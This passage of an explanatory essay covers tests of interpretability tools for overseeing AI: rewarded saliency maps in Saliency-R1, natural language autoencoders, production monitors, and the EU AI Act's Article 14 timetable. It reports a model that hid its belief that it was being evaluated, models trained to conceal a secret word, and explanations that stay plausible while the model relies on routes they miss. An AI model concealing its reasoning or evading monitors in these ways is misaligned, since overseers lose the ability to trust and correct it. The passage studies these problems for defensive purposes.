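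Researchers disagree more about tests of whether a tool helps people. Saulières recommends a user study for every method, while Jacovi and Goldberg argue that helping people isn't evidence of faithfulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues say their team at Google DeepMind now prefers to measure progress by results on tasks that stand in for the real problem. This is close to Saulières's view, though the tasks needn't involve a user study.

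Usefulness and faithfulness both matter for oversight. A faithful map doesn't help if nobody can read it, and a persuasive but unfaithful one could make people trust a dangerous agent. So it makes sense to run the user study only on tools that have already passed the other tests. The study should also include agents that behave well for bad reasons, because people who only watch videos of such agents are likely to approve them.

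### When the map is part of the training

A tool that passes all these tests on one agent may fail them on an agent whose training rewarded good-looking explanations.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to produce saliency maps that match human judgement. Each training image came with a box around the part that a person would need to answer the question. The model earned reward for a correct answer, for the right format, and for a high value of

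saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image.

The maps add up how much each part of the image contributes directly, through the model's attention layers, to the reasoning the model writes first, and through that reasoning to the words of the answer. After training, the average share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 19.26% to 30.08%. A version trained without the saliency reward reached 25.32%, so that reward probably accounts for less than half of the rise.

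*Saliency-R1* treats this share as a measure of faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it measures plausibility. If a model guesses the answer from the background, a faithful map should highlight the background, but this reward would penalise the model for that map.

The model can respond to that penalty by using the region in the box, as Gong and colleagues intend, or by continuing to use the background through routes the map doesn't count. The map ignores indirect contributions, and the network's representation of a patch inside the box may already include information from outside the box, as in Huang and Chang's counting network.

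Some evidence suggests that the reward did what Gong and colleagues intended. The full model did 1.5% better on average across nine benchmarks than the version without the saliency reward. A model trained on the saliency reward alone came within 0.6% of the full model even though it received no reward for correct answers, so it apparently learned something useful about where to look.

That doesn't show that the maps are still faithful. Gong and colleagues ran their main erasure tests on a smaller base model that hadn't been through this training. To check the trained model, someone could cover the box and the background in turn and see whether the answer now depends on the box as much as the map indicates. It would also help to keep a different kind of map out of the training and use it only for checking.

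Nor does a map have to change by accident, because people can deliberately alter a network's maps while leaving its behaviour almost the same.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Decoders can produce sentences as well as images. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced one such decoder. One network, the verbalizer, turns a language model's activation into an English description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original activation, but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

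Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods supported this finding. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. The benchmark is a version of the usefulness test with AI auditors instead of people.

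Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful round trip from activation to sentence and back shows only that the sentence contains enough information to identify the activation, which a false sentence can also do. Suppose a model has two internal states, "about to refuse" and "about to agree". If the verbalizer calls them "a red door" and "a blue door", and the reconstructor learns the same code, the round trip is perfect even though neither description is true. Real verbalizers and reconstructors start as copies of the model they describe, which probably makes such an arbitrary code less likely, but a sentence could still be partly true and partly code.

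Some evidence suggests that a description can identify an activation almost uniquely and still be less informative about certain facts than a linear probe, which is a much simpler tool. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

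The text might also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, just as an image decoder can draw a warning lamp as lit because lamps are usually lit. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that verbalizers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they describe, which would be expected if they relied on their own knowledge instead of the activations. A suitable baseline is a language model that receives the same prompt but no activations. If its descriptions are equally accurate, access to the activations did not make the verbalizer more accurate.

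Secrets that don't appear in the prompt make a harder test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and put the difference into words, which revealed the secret for most of the models. This is encouraging, but the subtraction makes the task much easier because it isolates what the extra training changed. An overseer may not have an earlier version of the model that is known to be sound.

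These tools also suit the editing test. Someone could rewrite "this is a test" as "this is a real user", have the reconstructor turn the new sentence into an activation, and insert that activation into the model. If the model then behaves as it does with real users, the original sentence probably described something the model uses. Inserting random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect came from disruption.

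Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). But Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

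### What European law asks of interpretation tools

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to enable human overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

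Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. It doesn't require providers to supply a saliency map or a decoder, or set a standard of faithfulness for those that do. Still, a map that misleads overseers would make it harder to argue that they can interpret the output correctly. The article also requires that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, but it doesn't mention over-reliance on the explanation, which can be just as risky.

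The rule doesn't apply to any system yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. For machinery, which includes many robots, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

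Systems already on the market when the rule takes effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation cites delays in technical standards as one reason for changing the timetable. Those standards could still specify how providers should test interpretation tools.
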